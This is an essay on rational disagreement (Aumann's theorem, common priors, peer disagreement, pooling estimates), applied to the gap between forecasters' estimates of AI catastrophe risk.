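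Someone with blurred vision can know something without knowing that she knows it. Clarisse sees a rectangle from a distance and can't distinguish sizes that differ by only half a centimeter in height, width or both. If it measures 10 by 10 cm, she knows that it isn't 11 by 10.5. But for all she can tell, it is 10.5 by 10.5, and in that case she couldn't have ruled out 11 by 10.5. Walter sees nothing. Lederman chooses the possible sizes so that Clarisse gives a particular claim a probability of 1/2 whatever she sees, while Walter gives it 5/8. They disagree even when Clarisse knows exactly what she knows, because Walter can't tell when that is so. Judgments about AI are surely at least as imprecise, but it is hard to say how much disagreement this would produce.

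The last assumption, that people update only on truths, seems to me the least likely to be common knowledge in practice.

Lederman's example has two states, α and β, which are equally likely under the shared prior. One person, Yes, becomes certain of β whichever state is true, and another, Maybe, learns nothing. If β is true, Yes has made no error. But Maybe knows that Yes would have been just as certain in α, and so learns nothing from Yes's certainty. Yes continues to give α a probability of 0, and Maybe continues to give it 1/2. In the AI debate, people often treat a reported experiment or a plausible argument as settled, and others reasonably wonder whether it is.

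These examples prove that a public disagreement between rational people doesn't show that their priors differ. They are less convincing as explanations of a large gap. Odds's second prior has to favor state 5 by exactly the right amount to keep him at 1/3, and Lederman admits that some of his finite examples feel artificial. The example of Yes and Maybe needs no such fine-tuning, but the gap there equals the probability that Maybe gives to Yes being wrong, so a gap of 20 percentage points would require Maybe to have a 20% credence that Yes was certain of something false.

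### Reasoning that isn't finished

The discussion so far has assumed that people immediately see everything that follows from their evidence. Suppose Ann and Bob are looking at the same 30-digit number, chosen at random, and want to know whether it is prime. An ideal reasoner would be certain of the answer immediately. Ann knows only that about one in 69 numbers of this size is prime, so she says 1.4%. Bob has checked that no prime below 100 divides it, which raises his credence to about 12%. They have the same prior and the same evidence, but Bob has done more of the calculation.

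The arguments for expecting an AI catastrophe are long, and one reader may have noticed a gap or a consequence that another has missed. Many of the experts Field surveyed had barely heard of instrumental convergence. Unfinished reasoning could therefore explain much of the disagreement among people who haven't looked at the subject closely.

The economist Robin Hanson examined such cases in *For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?* (2003). A "Bayesian wannabe" wants to reason like an ideal Bayesian but lacks the computing power. Hanson's argument depends on a person's *error*, the difference between her estimate and the one an ideal reasoner would make from the same evidence. Her *average error* is this error averaged over all the possible states. It is the same whichever state is actual, so private evidence about the state is irrelevant to it.

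Hanson proved that if two wannabes agree that their estimates satisfy certain easily checked consistency conditions, they can knowingly disagree about a question only if they also disagree, to a similar degree, about an average error. As a simplified example, suppose it is common knowledge that Ann's estimate is 20% and Bob's is 0.12%, and that the probability of catastrophe given only their common knowledge is 5%. By the reasoning in Aumann's proof, ideal reasoners with their evidence would average 5%, so Ann is 15 points too high on average and Bob is nearly 5 points too low. If they agreed that the figure was 5%, each could see the error and correct for it. To keep disagreeing, they must disagree about that figure, which they could in principle calculate from their shared prior without any private evidence.

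If Hanson is right, a member of the concerned group can't fully explain the disagreement by saying "I have seen things you haven't." She must also think that the skeptic is miscalculating or that the two of them have different priors. The result doesn't show who is miscalculating. The disagreement can still be rational, because the calculation may be too hard for both of them, just as two good mathematicians can give different odds on an unproved conjecture. The result also doesn't cover people who can't agree that their estimates meet the consistency conditions.

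### How much doubt a lasting gap needs

Cowen and Hanson's general reply to attempts to explain disagreement by such imperfections is that small doubts can justify only small disagreements. If Mary thinks that John may have misheard her, or may be insincere, her credence should be an average of what she would believe if he had misheard or were insincere and what she would believe if neither were true, weighted by how likely she thinks each case is. If she has only a slight doubt about John, her credence should be close to what she would believe with no doubt at all.

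The private-evidence example gives an idea of the amounts. Ann and Bob start at 17% and 0.1%, and each would move to 2% on learning that the other's number was a sound summary of independent evidence. Suppose that, after hearing the number, each still gives some probability to its being worthless. Their credences then come out as follows:

| Chance that the other's number is worthless | Ann | Bob | Ratio of their odds |
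|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1 |
| 10% | 3.5% | 1.8% | 2 |
| 50% | 9.4% | 1.0% | 10 |
| 90% | 15.3% | 0.3% | 62 |
| 100% | 16.8% | 0.1% | 200 |

If each person thinks there is a 10% chance that the other's number is worthless, nearly all of the gap still disappears. For the gap to shrink by only 0.7 bits, as it did in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, each would have to be about 97% sure that the other's number was worthless. The participants may have allowed for the other side's views before they began, so we can't infer their actual level of distrust from this calculation. Still, ordinary doubt about the other person's reasoning is far too weak to explain why the gap shrank so little.

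Even when Ann and Bob's reasoning is unfinished because the calculation is too hard for both of them, each has reason to give weight to the other's estimate. Cowen and Hanson argue that a person who can't tell which line of thought is most reliable should want to average over many of them. Bob's estimate is useful to Ann because it comes from a different mind working on the same problem, even if he has no evidence that she lacks. She can discount it heavily only if she has reason to think his reasoning is much worse than hers.

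A forum post, *Aumann's Agreement Revisited*, seems to show that moderate doubt about another person's rationality can sustain a large disagreement. Two people each get a private signal about a coin toss that is right 99% of the time, and the signals conflict. If they trusted each other fully, both would move to 50%. Instead, each is sure of their own rationality but thinks there is a 20% chance that the other is irrational and would have announced the opposite result regardless. After they compare estimates, each person's estimate of the chance that they are wrong about the coin rises from 1% to only 4.6%, while their estimate of the chance that the other is irrational rises from 20% to about 93%. This is because the other person's irrationality is a much likelier explanation for the conflict than the failure of a signal that is wrong only 1% of the time.

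A commenter on the post objected that this explanation leaves another disagreement to explain, because people's estimates of each other's trustworthiness should converge too. The objection is a good one, since each person in the example is certain of their own rationality and doubts the other's without any evidence that could justify the difference. Cowen and Hanson think most real disagreements work this way, and they cite a survey in which 94% of university professors rated themselves better at their jobs than their average colleague. But if Ann and Bob each favor their own judgment before they have any evidence about which of them reasons better, they didn't start from the same prior.

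## Whether rational people must start from the same prior

Economists call the assumption that everyone starts from the same prior the *common prior assumption*. Aumann defended it in 1998 by arguing that "differences in probabilities should reflect differences in information only" (quoted by Lederman). Suppose two jurors have heard the same testimony, but one is far surer than the other that the defendant is guilty. Something besides the testimony must explain the difference, perhaps temperament, which is not evidence about the crime.

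Philosophers discuss a similar idea under the name *Uniqueness*, the thesis that a body of evidence permits only one rational attitude to a claim. Roger White and Richard Feldman have defended versions of it. In the version Lederman spells out, there is a single prior, and a rational person's credence in any claim is the probability this prior assigns to it, conditional on her evidence. Nobody needs to have ever held the prior, because it only measures how strongly evidence supports claims. If Uniqueness is true, what we now know about AI supports only one probability of catastrophe, and at least one of the two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's study has misjudged it.

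White's best-known argument for Uniqueness is that its denial, *permissivism*, makes belief look arbitrary. Suppose Ann has read everything about AI risk and learns that 20% and 0.12% are both rational responses to what she has read. It seems she could then choose between them by tossing a coin instead of thinking.

### Where a prior comes from

Suppose you believed that fleas sing, then learned that an experimenter had caused the belief by tampering with your brain. You would presumably give it up. In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, Hanson (2006) generalizes this into an argument for common priors. He gives each person a *pre-prior*, which describes what she would believe if she didn't know which priors she and everyone else had received.

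Suppose Ann's prior for an AI catastrophe is 20%, Bob's is 0.12%, and they have the same evidence. Applied to Ann, Hanson's argument has four steps:

1. Ann's prior should equal what her pre-prior implies once she learns which priors she and Bob received. Hanson calls this condition *pre-rationality*.
2. Nature was just as likely to hand out the two priors the other way around. This is so if AI is dangerous, and also if it is safe.
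3. Ann's pre-prior must therefore give catastrophe the same probability whichever way around nature handed them out.
4. By pre-rationality, that probability is 20% as things are and 0.12% if nature had swapped the priors. It can't be both, so Ann has to give up her prior, pre-rationality or her belief that a swap was equally likely.

If Ann keeps both her 20% and pre-rationality, she must believe that nature tended to make her a worrier in worlds where worry was appropriate. She must also believe that she can learn nothing more about AI from Bob's prior once she knows her own. Bob must believe the reverse. Ordinary accounts of where attitudes come from support neither belief. If there were a gene for pessimism, chance would determine whether Ann and her sister each inherited it, regardless of how hard it is to control an AI system. Hanson thinks the same is true of attitudes children copy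 from adults. A pessimism shared by the whole species might be acceptable, but it couldn't explain why Ann and Bob differ.

The weak point is pre-rationality, which requires Ann to treat any prior she might have had as correct for the circumstances in which she would have had it. If she had been born in the twelfth century, she would probably have believed that bloodletting cures fevers, but she needn't conclude that it would have cured them. She can say that she would have been wrong, just as she can say that she would have been wrong about AI if she had had Bob's prior. The laws of probability allow this. Still, Ann should be able to say why she thinks she got the better prior, and if her only reason is that prior itself, Bob has an equally good reason to prefer his.

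Cowen and Hanson suspect that most people would answer that they reason better than others. That answer violates what Cowen and Hanson call *indexical independence*. A person's view of who reasons better should depend on things like experience and education, not on which person he happens to be. John violates this principle if he trusts his own reasoning over Mary's before he has any evidence about either of them, while admitting that he would have trusted hers if he had been Mary.

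In "Are Disagreements Honest?", Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson don't claim to know which priors are rational. They accuse people of dishonesty, meaning that people break standards they apply to others. People readily criticize others for overrating themselves, such as a manager who picks himself to give the important presentation, or the sociologists in one survey, almost half of whom expected to become one of the top ten leaders in their field. Both sides of the AI dispute are open to the charge of dishonesty, though either might be right, because each may judge the other by a test that it passes itself. A safety researcher may discount engineers because they haven't studied the arguments, and an engineer may discount safety researchers because they haven't built products.

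### The case for different priors

Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists let people have their own preferences but not their own prior probabilities. Standard decision theory derives both preferences and probabilities from a person's choices, and nobody thinks all rational people must like the same food. Subjective Bayesians think probabilities are just as personal. They require people to have coherent credences and to update them by conditionalizing on their evidence, but otherwise let each person choose a prior.

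Morris also described an argument against common priors that uses Aumann's theorem as a premise. The theorem implies that rational people who share a prior can't publicly disagree. People who seem rational publicly disagree all the time, so, on this argument, they must have different priors. Lederman gives the examples of scientists who have debated each other for decades and jurors who remain divided after a long trial, and these people seem as rational as anyone.

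He replies that the theorem needs the hidden assumptions from the previous section, so people who share a prior can sometimes disagree publicly. A defender of common priors could also say that the scientists and jurors fall short of an ideal that nobody fully meets. That position is easy to defend logically, but it makes "irrational" a much weaker criticism. The argument is weaker still as a defense of the two groups in the AI dispute, because it has to assume that they are rational, which is what we want to find out.

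Betting offers a way to detect different priors without assuming that anyone is rational in this demanding sense. Hellman and Pintér (2025), in *Consistent Beliefs without Common Prior*, attribute the underlying result to Morris. Roughly, a group's beliefs could have come from one prior that rules out none of their possible states of mind exactly when there is no bet that some would expect to win and none would expect to lose, whatever they had learned. If Ann always says 20% and Bob always says 0.12%, a bet at 5% attracts both of them, so their beliefs could not have come from such a prior.

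A serious problem with subjective Bayesianism, as Cowen and Hanson point out, is that it makes nearly every belief rational. Someone could be 99% sure of catastrophe because their prior treats tea leaves as an excellent guide to the future. Subjective Bayesians also usually insist that a person keep the same prior from one day to the next, since otherwise almost any series of statements would count as rational. Cowen and Hanson ask why this rule should apply only within one person. If today's Ann must share a prior with yesterday's Ann because one caused the other, then parents and children should share one too, and so should all humans, since they have common ancestors. A subjective Bayesian can reply that a person is a single mind planning its own future and a family isn't, but that reply is about what makes plans coherent and is no reason to think that Ann's prior is more accurate than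 Bob's.

Disagreement still has limits without a common prior, and *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* disputes the idea that "anything can happen" in that case. Aumann's proof implies that if two people's priors, given what is common knowledge between them, differ by only one percentage point, their publicly known credences can't differ by more than one point.

Many permissivists take a middle position, holding that evidence rules out some priors but allows several. Thomas Kelly, drawing on William James, argues that people can reasonably differ in how they balance the goals of believing truths and avoiding errors. Miriam Schoenfield uses her version to answer White's coin-toss objection. Ann thinks her standards for weighing evidence lead to accurate beliefs. By those standards 20% is a better estimate than 0.12%, so she has a reason not to toss a coin, even if she accepts that Bob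 is rational by his own standards.

This answers the charge that Ann's choice is arbitrary from her point of view. It doesn't explain why she should trust standards that she may have acquired by accident, which was Hanson's question. It also doesn't establish how far apart rational people's priors can be. It would be strange to call one forecaster irrational for saying 21% when another says 20%, but someone can agree with that and still reject a gap of 7.7 bits.

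### Two attempts to find an objective prior

The dispute would be easier to settle if someone could identify the one rational prior. One traditional method is to count outcomes in a class of similar past cases. But advanced AI resembles two classes of cases that suggest different priors. Most technologies did not destroy their makers, while many species died out when a more intelligent one arrived.

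Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule turns such counts into probabilities. If something has happened s times in n trials, the rule gives it a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) on the next trial. Someone who counts 1,000 important technologies, none of which wiped out humanity, gets 1/1,002, or about 0.1%. Someone else might count four other kinds of humans, including the Neanderthals and Denisovans, who were alive when our species began to spread around the world. All four died out, so the rule gives 5/6, or about 83%.

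Both counts are open to objections. The list of technologies could not include one that destroyed humanity, because nobody would be left to add it. Rats, crows and wheat have all done well alongside humans, so a count of all species would give a much lower figure than a count of our closest relatives. It is also unclear how much our ancestors contributed to the disappearance of the other human species.

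Averaging the two figures still requires choosing how much weight to give each. Someone who gives the human relatives a weight of 24% and the technologies the rest gets about 20%, close to the concerned group's median. To get the skeptics' 0.12%, the weight on the human relatives would have to be about one in 4,000. A skeptic might defend that weight by saying that people design AI systems, whereas no one designed *Homo sapiens* to serve Neanderthals. That is a reasonable argument about AI, but we can't determine how much weight it should have by counting past cases.

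The other traditional method is to prefer simple hypotheses. Ray Solomonoff made this precise in the 1960s by measuring a hypothesis's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates its predictions. If that length is K(h) bits for hypothesis h, the prior gives h a weight of 2^(−K(h)), so each extra bit halves the weight.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, however. The *invariance theorem* limits this dependence. For any two general-purpose languages U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every hypothesis h,

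K_U(h) ≤ K_V(h) + c

The proof uses a translator, written in U, that runs V programs. Putting the translator in front of the shortest program for h in V gives a program for h in U. The constant c is the translator's length, which is the same for every h.

With enough data, the constant stops mattering. If each observation shifts the odds by one bit toward the right hypothesis, 500 observations erase a 500-bit head start for the wrong one. But when evidence is scarce, the constant can matter more than everything else. It can change the odds between two hypotheses by up to the combined length of the two translators, one for each direction. Even a compact translator usually takes hundreds of bits, while the gap between the concerned group and the skeptics is less than eight bits.

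So simplicity can't settle the AI dispute unless people first agree on a language. In a language with a short word for "goal", it takes few words to describe an AI system that pursues a goal at everyone's expense. In a language whose basic terms concern the statistics of text, that description might be long, while "the system will go on imitating helpful writing" might be short. Computer scientists have also proved that no program can calculate K in general.

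There could still be one rational prior that nobody knows how to find, so these failures don't refute Uniqueness, but they make it hard to blame anyone for not having found that prior.

### When different priors stop mattering

Bayesians have often replied that priors don't matter much in the long run. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a result of this kind in 1962. Suppose two people watch the same endless stream of data, and neither gives zero probability to anything the other considers possible. Each should then be certain that their predictions will *merge*, meaning that the largest gap between their probabilities for claims about the rest of the stream will shrink toward zero.

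QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture on the theorem, simulates two people watching a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. At first one of them expects 11% heads and the other 89%. After 600 tosses, their probabilities for heads on the next toss differ by only about one percentage point. But there is still a claim about the coin's long-run behavior on which they differ by 23 points, down from 99 at the start. (The theorem doesn't strictly cover a coin with one fixed bias, but a related result does.)

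Merging can fail completely if the two people disagree about what is possible. QuantEcon describes cases in which one person is certain of something about an infinite stream of data and the other is certain that it is false. No finite amount of data contradicts either of them, so their beliefs stay as far apart as possible.

Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees agreement only about future data, which may not be what people want to know. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, studied people who are slightly unsure what the data mean. In one of their examples, inspectors search for a secret nuclear weapons program. Radioactive residue at three sites would look like proof, but if the inspectors found it in every building in the country, we would start to suspect the instruments.

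Suppose Ann and Bob both know from years of safety tests that AI models misbehave in 30% of tests. They will agree about what the next thousand tests will find. But if Ann thinks a 30% rate is four times as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one, and Bob thinks it is equally likely in both, then Ann has gained two bits of evidence of danger and Bob none. More tests of the same kind won't settle their disagreement, because they can reveal only the rate, which both already know.

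Acemoglu and colleagues proved that even very slight uncertainty about how informative signals are can lead to lasting disagreement. Each person can be almost sure of eventually learning the truth, and also almost sure that the two of them will end up with substantially different beliefs. This can happen if the probability they give to signals being far more or less informative than expected falls off slowly, as in a log-normal distribution. If it falls off fast, as in a normal distribution, they still end up agreeing. Where lasting disagreement is possible, two people's beliefs can stay close for a long time and then move apart again.

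A stream of evidence about AI would also have to be long enough for opinions to merge, which happens in the limit. The catastrophe in dispute would happen at most once, and it would end the observations.

### When the same report drives people apart

The physicist E. T. Jaynes gave an example, quoted in *Aumann's Agreement Revisited*, in which a single report brings two people closer together and drives two others apart. A Mr. N appears on television and claims that a common drug is unsafe. Three viewers are all certain that he would say this if the drug were unsafe, but they differ in how likely they think he would be to say it if the drug were safe:

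| Viewer | Credence that the drug is safe, before | Chance of the warning if the drug is safe | Credence that the drug is safe, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1% | 8.3% |
| B | 10% | 30% | 3.2% |
| C | 90% | 99% | 89.9% |

A trusts Mr. N, B thinks he is erratic, and C thinks he would say anything for attention. A's and B's odds that the drug is safe differ by a factor of 81 before the broadcast and 2.7 after it. A and C start with the same odds, but after the broadcast their odds differ by a factor of 99, or 6.6 bits, even though nobody has made a mistake.

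A and C both lower their credence, but by very different amounts. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, examine the more extreme case in which the same evidence moves two people in opposite directions. If the first person's credence starts no higher than the second's, the evidence drives them further apart in this way exactly when the likelihood ratio is below 1 for the first and above 1 for the second. In one of their examples, recast here as an election, one person gives a candidate a 10% chance of winning and the other gives her 90%. Both think there is a 50% chance that a fair coin will "match" the election, with heads for a win and tails for a loss. After the coin lands heads, the first puts the chance of a match at 10% and the second puts it at 90%.

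Something like this can easily happen with AI. Suppose a company announces that its new model is too dangerous to release. Ann, who is already worried, thinks companies usually hide bad news, so she finds the announcement three times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. Bob thinks a company with a truly dangerous model would keep quiet, while a company with an ordinary model would boast about its power, so he finds the announcement half as likely if the danger is real. The announcement therefore makes Ann more worried and Bob less worried.

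Nielsen and Stewart also generalized Blackwell and Dubins's theorem by weakening its condition on what the two people consider possible. Under the weaker condition, a person who expects to share endless evidence with someone else should be certain that the two will either reach consensus or polarize, but may be unsure which.

### How much a theoretical argument is worth

Much of the case for expecting a catastrophe consists of theoretical arguments, such as the one for instrumental convergence. Some people think these arguments are strong evidence, while others give them little weight until experiments support them. This difference in worldview may partly explain the gap between the two groups.

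We can treat an argument like Mr. N's warning. The evidence is that intelligent people have found a persuasive argument for catastrophe and that critics haven't found a decisive flaw. We would expect this if AI were dangerous, so the strength of the evidence depends on how often people would find an equally persuasive argument if AI were safe.

Suppose that Ann and Bob both start at 0.12% and that the argument is their only evidence. To reach 20%, Ann needs a likelihood ratio of 208. Since no probability is greater than 1, she must think that such a persuasive argument would have at most a 1 in 208 chance of appearing if the world were safe. That requires a great deal of trust in theory, so a worried person could more plausibly reach 20% by starting from a higher prior or by combining the argument with experimental results.

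Distrust of theory can't explain the skeptics' figure of 0.12% on its own either. If Bob thinks that persuasive arguments for catastrophe are worthless as evidence, his likelihood ratio is 1 and his credence doesn't change. If he started at 1%, he would still need about three bits of evidence for safety to get down to 0.12%. A very low estimate therefore requires either a very low prior or good evidence that AI is safe.

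Jaynes's other example in *Aumann's Agreement Revisited* suggests why more arguments may not persuade a skeptic. In a test of telepathy, Gloria Stewart guessed 9,410 cards correctly out of 37,100, when about 7,420 would be expected by chance. That is too many to plausibly be luck, but a flaw in the experiment could explain it. Someone who began with a 2% credence in telepathy and 0.5% in a flaw should now be 80% confident of telepathy. But someone who began with one in a million for telepathy and 10% for a flaw should now be almost certain of a flaw. In the same way, ten arguments for catastrophe that share an assumption may leave a skeptic more confident that the assumption is wrong.

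Moderate disagreements about each step of a long argument can also produce an enormous disagreement about its conclusion. Suppose catastrophe requires six steps. Someone who gives each step a 76% chance, given the steps before it, ends up near 20%, while someone who gives each step 33% ends up near 0.13%. Many worried people would reject this setup because they think there are several routes to catastrophe and that blocking one leaves the others open. If they are right, multiplying the steps of a single route makes the total too low.

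How far to trust theory here is partly an empirical question, since theorists have made alarming predictions before. Paul Ehrlich wrongly predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Leo Szilard was right in 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible, five years before anyone discovered fission. Ann and Bob could compile a longer list and count the successes, but they would first have to agree on which predictions resemble the ones about AI.

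## What finding out that an equal disagrees should change

Suppose Ann puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 20%, Bob puts it at 0.12%, and neither can show that their own prior is better. They still have to decide how to respond to the disagreement, because it suggests that at least one of them has made a mistake, and neither has any guarantee that it was the other. Philosophers have mostly studied this problem for *epistemic peers*, people who are equally well informed and equally good at judging the question. *Conciliatory* views hold that you should move your estimate toward that of a peer who disagrees with you, and *steadfast* views hold that you may often keep it unchanged.

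### The restaurant bill

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines that you and four friends agree to add a 20% tip to a restaurant bill and split the total evenly. You work out in your head that each share is $43, but one friend gets $45. The two of you have done this many times, and when you disagreed, she was right as often as you were. Neither of you is unusually tired or has had more wine than the other. Christensen thinks you should now give the two answers roughly equal credence.

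Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) defends the *equal weight view*. On this view, a friend is your peer if, before thinking the question through, you would have thought the two of you equally likely to be mistaken in a disagreement like the one you now have. Once you learn that a peer disagrees with you, your credence that you are right should be one half.

He argues that anything higher leads to absurdity. Suppose you and a friend judge a long series of horse races, and whenever the two of you disagree, you are 70% confident that you are right. After a hundred disagreements, you would expect to have been right in about 70. You would conclude that you are the better judge without ever checking who won.

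The equal weight view doesn't require you to take every answer seriously. If your friend says each share is $450, which is more than the whole bill, you can dismiss her answer. Christensen explains that checking a share against the total is far more reliable than mental arithmetic, and your friend evidently hasn't done it.

But finding her answer very improbable isn't enough reason to dismiss it. In another of Christensen's examples, your friend has one ticket in a million-ticket lottery, and its entry is the sum of three numbers printed on it. You add them and find that the sum doesn't match the winning number. She adds them and says she has won. You were rightly more than 99.9999% sure that she hadn't, but she is as good at adding as you are, so your confidence should fall a long way. Likewise, a skeptic can't dismiss the concerned group just because he finds catastrophe very improbable.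 He needs a reason to think his way of reaching that estimate is more reliable than theirs.

### What happens to the original evidence

Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal weight view leaves out the evidence the two people were judging. Suppose they share a substantial body of evidence that supports a credence of 0.2 in a hypothesis, but one person's credence is 0.8 and the other's is 0.2. On the equal weight view, both should move to 0.5, whatever the evidence supports. Kelly finds it strange that the evidence should stop mattering once people have reacted to it.

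The problem is worse if both people have made the same mistake. Suppose their credences are 0.7 and 0.9, but the evidence supports only 0.3. They compare credences and settle on 0.8. According to the equal weight view, 0.8 is now the rational credence, although neither person's credence was rational before. Two colleagues at an AI safety organization who had both overrated the same argument could reassure each other this way.

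Kelly's alternative is the *total evidence view*, on which what the two people should believe depends on both the original evidence and how each of them judged it. Both should usually revise their opinions, but the person who misjudged the evidence should revise more. Opinions count for more when there are many of them and the original evidence is weak.

Some steadfast philosophers hold that whoever judged the evidence correctly may ignore a dissenting peer. Kelly defended something close to this in 2005 but now rejects it. He imagines a mathematician whose proof of a famous conjecture is sound, but whose colleagues each independently declare it unsound. She should become less confident, because she can't be certain that she is the one who judged it correctly. Christensen makes the same point with a doctor who works out a patient's dose and then learns that somebody earlier gave her a drug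 that makes 99% of people make mistakes in such tasks. Even if she is among the 1% who don't, she should ask someone to check the dose.

Kelly also thinks the equal weight view requires Uniqueness. Christensen once thought the two were closely related, but he said in an interview with 3:16 AM that he now considers them "pretty much separate issues."

The total evidence view seems more plausible to me as an account of what is rational, but it is hard to follow. If Ann and Bob try to apply it, each will reassess the arguments about AI and probably reach the same verdict as before. The view at least gives them a reason to keep examining the arguments instead of only comparing probabilities.

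### A dispute with no bill to check

The diners know they are peers because they have settled many similar disagreements with a calculator, and they can settle this one the same way. Nobody can look up whether AI will cause a catastrophe this century, and nobody has a track record on that sort of question. Ann and Bob also disagree about more than the final number. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, skeptics tend to expect gradual change and to think the world is resilient, while the concerned expect abrupt shifts. The two sides also disagree about how well humanity can coordinate and regulate AI.

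Elga thinks the equal weight view requires something different when a disagreement is connected to many others. He describes two friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible. They also disagree about most of the related questions they have discussed, such as whether human beings have souls and whether rights are central to ethics. So even when one of them sets aside her own reasoning about abortion, she expects her friend to get it wrong. She doesn't consider her friend a peer on this question, however clever and honest her friend is, so she needn't give their opinions equal weight. Ann might likewise not consider Bob a peer on the chance of AI catastrophe if she thinks he has been wrong about how fast AI would improve and about whether training can give a system unwanted goals.

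Elga rejects the reply that Ann should treat the whole cluster of questions as a single dispute and set aside her views on all of them. He argues that she would then have too little left to form any definite opinion of Bob's judgment. She can't rely on how well he judges other subjects, because they also disagree about how far skill in those subjects carries over to this one.

This answer works best when people have almost nothing in common, and Elga accepts that those who share much of their outlook should give each other's views significant weight. The two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's study nearly agreed about the arrival of powerful AI and about harm over the next thousand years. They seem to have enough common ground to judge each other's reasoning, so either group would find it hard to justify ignoring the other.

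Elga's answer also implies that people will mostly defer to those who already agree with them on related questions, an awkward consequence that he acknowledges. If the worried and the skeptics each count only their own side as peers, consulting peers will mainly make both sides more confident. Elga replies that his view still requires much more deference than most people show.

### More than one middle

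If Ann and Bob accept each other as peers and agree to meet in the middle, they still have to decide where the middle is. This is usually obvious in the philosophers' examples. Christensen's two weather forecasters, who put the chance of rain at 55% and 45%, would meet at 50% on any sensible rule. Kelly takes the equal weight view to mean that people at 0.5 and 0.1 should both move to 0.3, and Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, also describes it as going halfway. But Elga says that his view doesn't in general call for simple averaging, and Christensen doesn't offer an exact rule.

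For 20% and 0.12%, the rule matters a great deal. The average of the two probabilities is about 10%. The *geometric mean* of the odds, which is the square root of their product, is

√(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.017

That is a probability of about 1.7%. The odds for the two compromises differ by a factor of about 6.5, or 2.7 bits, more than a third of the original disagreement.

Averaging the probabilities makes sense if one of the two people has judged the evidence correctly and we can't tell which. If there is an even chance that the evidence supports 20% and an even chance that it supports 0.12%, our credence should be about 10%. The average can't fall below half the higher estimate, however low the other is. The geometric mean makes more sense if both have probably misjudged the strength of the evidence by some number of bits, and each is as likely to have erred upward as downward. The best guess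 is then midway between them in bits, about 3.9 bits from each.

The rules also behave differently when new evidence comes in. Suppose Ann and Bob learn something that they agree is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't. If they average first and then update, they get about 53%. If they update first and then average, they get about 36%. The results differ because Ann thought the evidence more likely than Bob did, so seeing it is also a reason to trust her judgment more, and averaging with equal weights after the update ignores this. With the geometric mean of the odds, they get about 15% in either order.

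But when the geometric mean is used to pool the parts of a probability separately, the results may not add up to the pooled total. Suppose Ann divides her 20% into 19% for a catastrophe through AI takeover and 1% for other routes, while Bob divides his 0.12% into 0.02% and 0.1%. Pooling each part separately gives about 0.7% and 0.3%, which add up to 1% instead of 1.7%. Averages of probabilities always add up. The geometric mean is also very sensitive to extreme estimates. If Bob said 0.0012% instead of 0.12%, the average would stay at about 10%, but the geometric mean would fall to about 0.17%. If he said zero, the geometric mean would be zero whatever Ann said.

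Neither rule is right if the two people share a prior and have independent evidence, as in the earlier example of private evidence. Multiplying their likelihood ratios then comes to this:

combined odds = Ann's odds × Bob's odds / prior odds

Combining estimates of 20% and 0.12% this way gives about 2.9% if the shared prior was 1%, and about 0.6% if it was 5%. This rule differs most clearly from the other two when people agree. If two people who both began at 1% have independently reached 20%, their combined evidence supports about 86%, whereas either kind of mean would leave them at 20%. If they reached 20% by reading the same papers, they should stay near 20%.

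The participants in the institute's study spent eight weeks discussing much the same material, so multiplying their two medians would count shared evidence twice. The choice between 10% and 1.7% is harder. It depends on whether we think one side is basically right about how strong the arguments are or think both sides have misjudged them.

### Whom to defer to

Most people haven't studied AI risk closely and want to know whose estimate to adopt. 80,000 Hours reports that AI specialists in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%. Superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy in short-range forecasting tournaments, put it at 0.38%. The two groups' odds differ by a factor of about eight, or three bits.

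Elga distinguishes two ways of deferring completely. You treat an adviser as an *expert* if you adopt whatever credence she has. You treat her as a *guru* if you trust her judgment but know something she doesn't, and so adopt the credence she would have if she knew it too. If X is your extra information and P′ is the adviser's set of credences, then for any claim H,

your credence in H, given that she has P′ = P′(H | X)

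If a weather forecaster gives rain a 5% chance but doesn't know that you have been seeding the clouds, you should adopt the probability she would give if you told her, rather than 5%.

This suggests combining generalists and specialists by giving the generalists the specialists' information and then asking for their judgment. The tournament came close to this, because the two groups argued at length, but they converged very little. We still have to decide whether the superforecasters didn't understand the specialists' reasons or understood them and found them weak. Elga thinks complete deference is rarely appropriate anyway, because nobody can be certain they have picked a good adviser.

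Specialists know more about AI, but they may have entered the field because they were already worried. Suppose 1,000 equally capable people read the arguments. Their median estimate of the risk is 1%, and 100 of them put it above 10%. Half of those 100 take jobs in AI safety, along with ten of the other 900. The field now has 60 people, 50 of whom put the risk above 10%, so a survey would find a median above 10% even though nobody learned anything after joining.

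If worried people would fill the field whether AI were dangerous or safe, the specialists' worry is weak evidence of danger, but it isn't evidence of safety. Their arguments are as good or bad as they would be coming from anyone else. It would be more informative to know how many specialists changed their minds after joining, and in which direction, though even that could reflect years spent among worried colleagues.

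Selection can also work in the other direction. Someone who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone may refuse to help build it, which leaves the companies with engineers who are less worried and who have money and pride at stake.

Superforecasters have the advantage of not having been chosen for their views on AI. But the Cosmos Institute essay points out that they earned their records on questions with short deadlines, where they could study similar past events and update their forecasts as news came in. Such a record is good evidence of careful judgment, but it is uncertain how far it applies to an unprecedented event decades away.

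### Counting heads

Agreement among many people can be very strong evidence. If 99 people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and they answer independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. Elga accepts the implication that if 99 people whom you consider peers have independently reached the opposite conclusion, their view should far outweigh yours.

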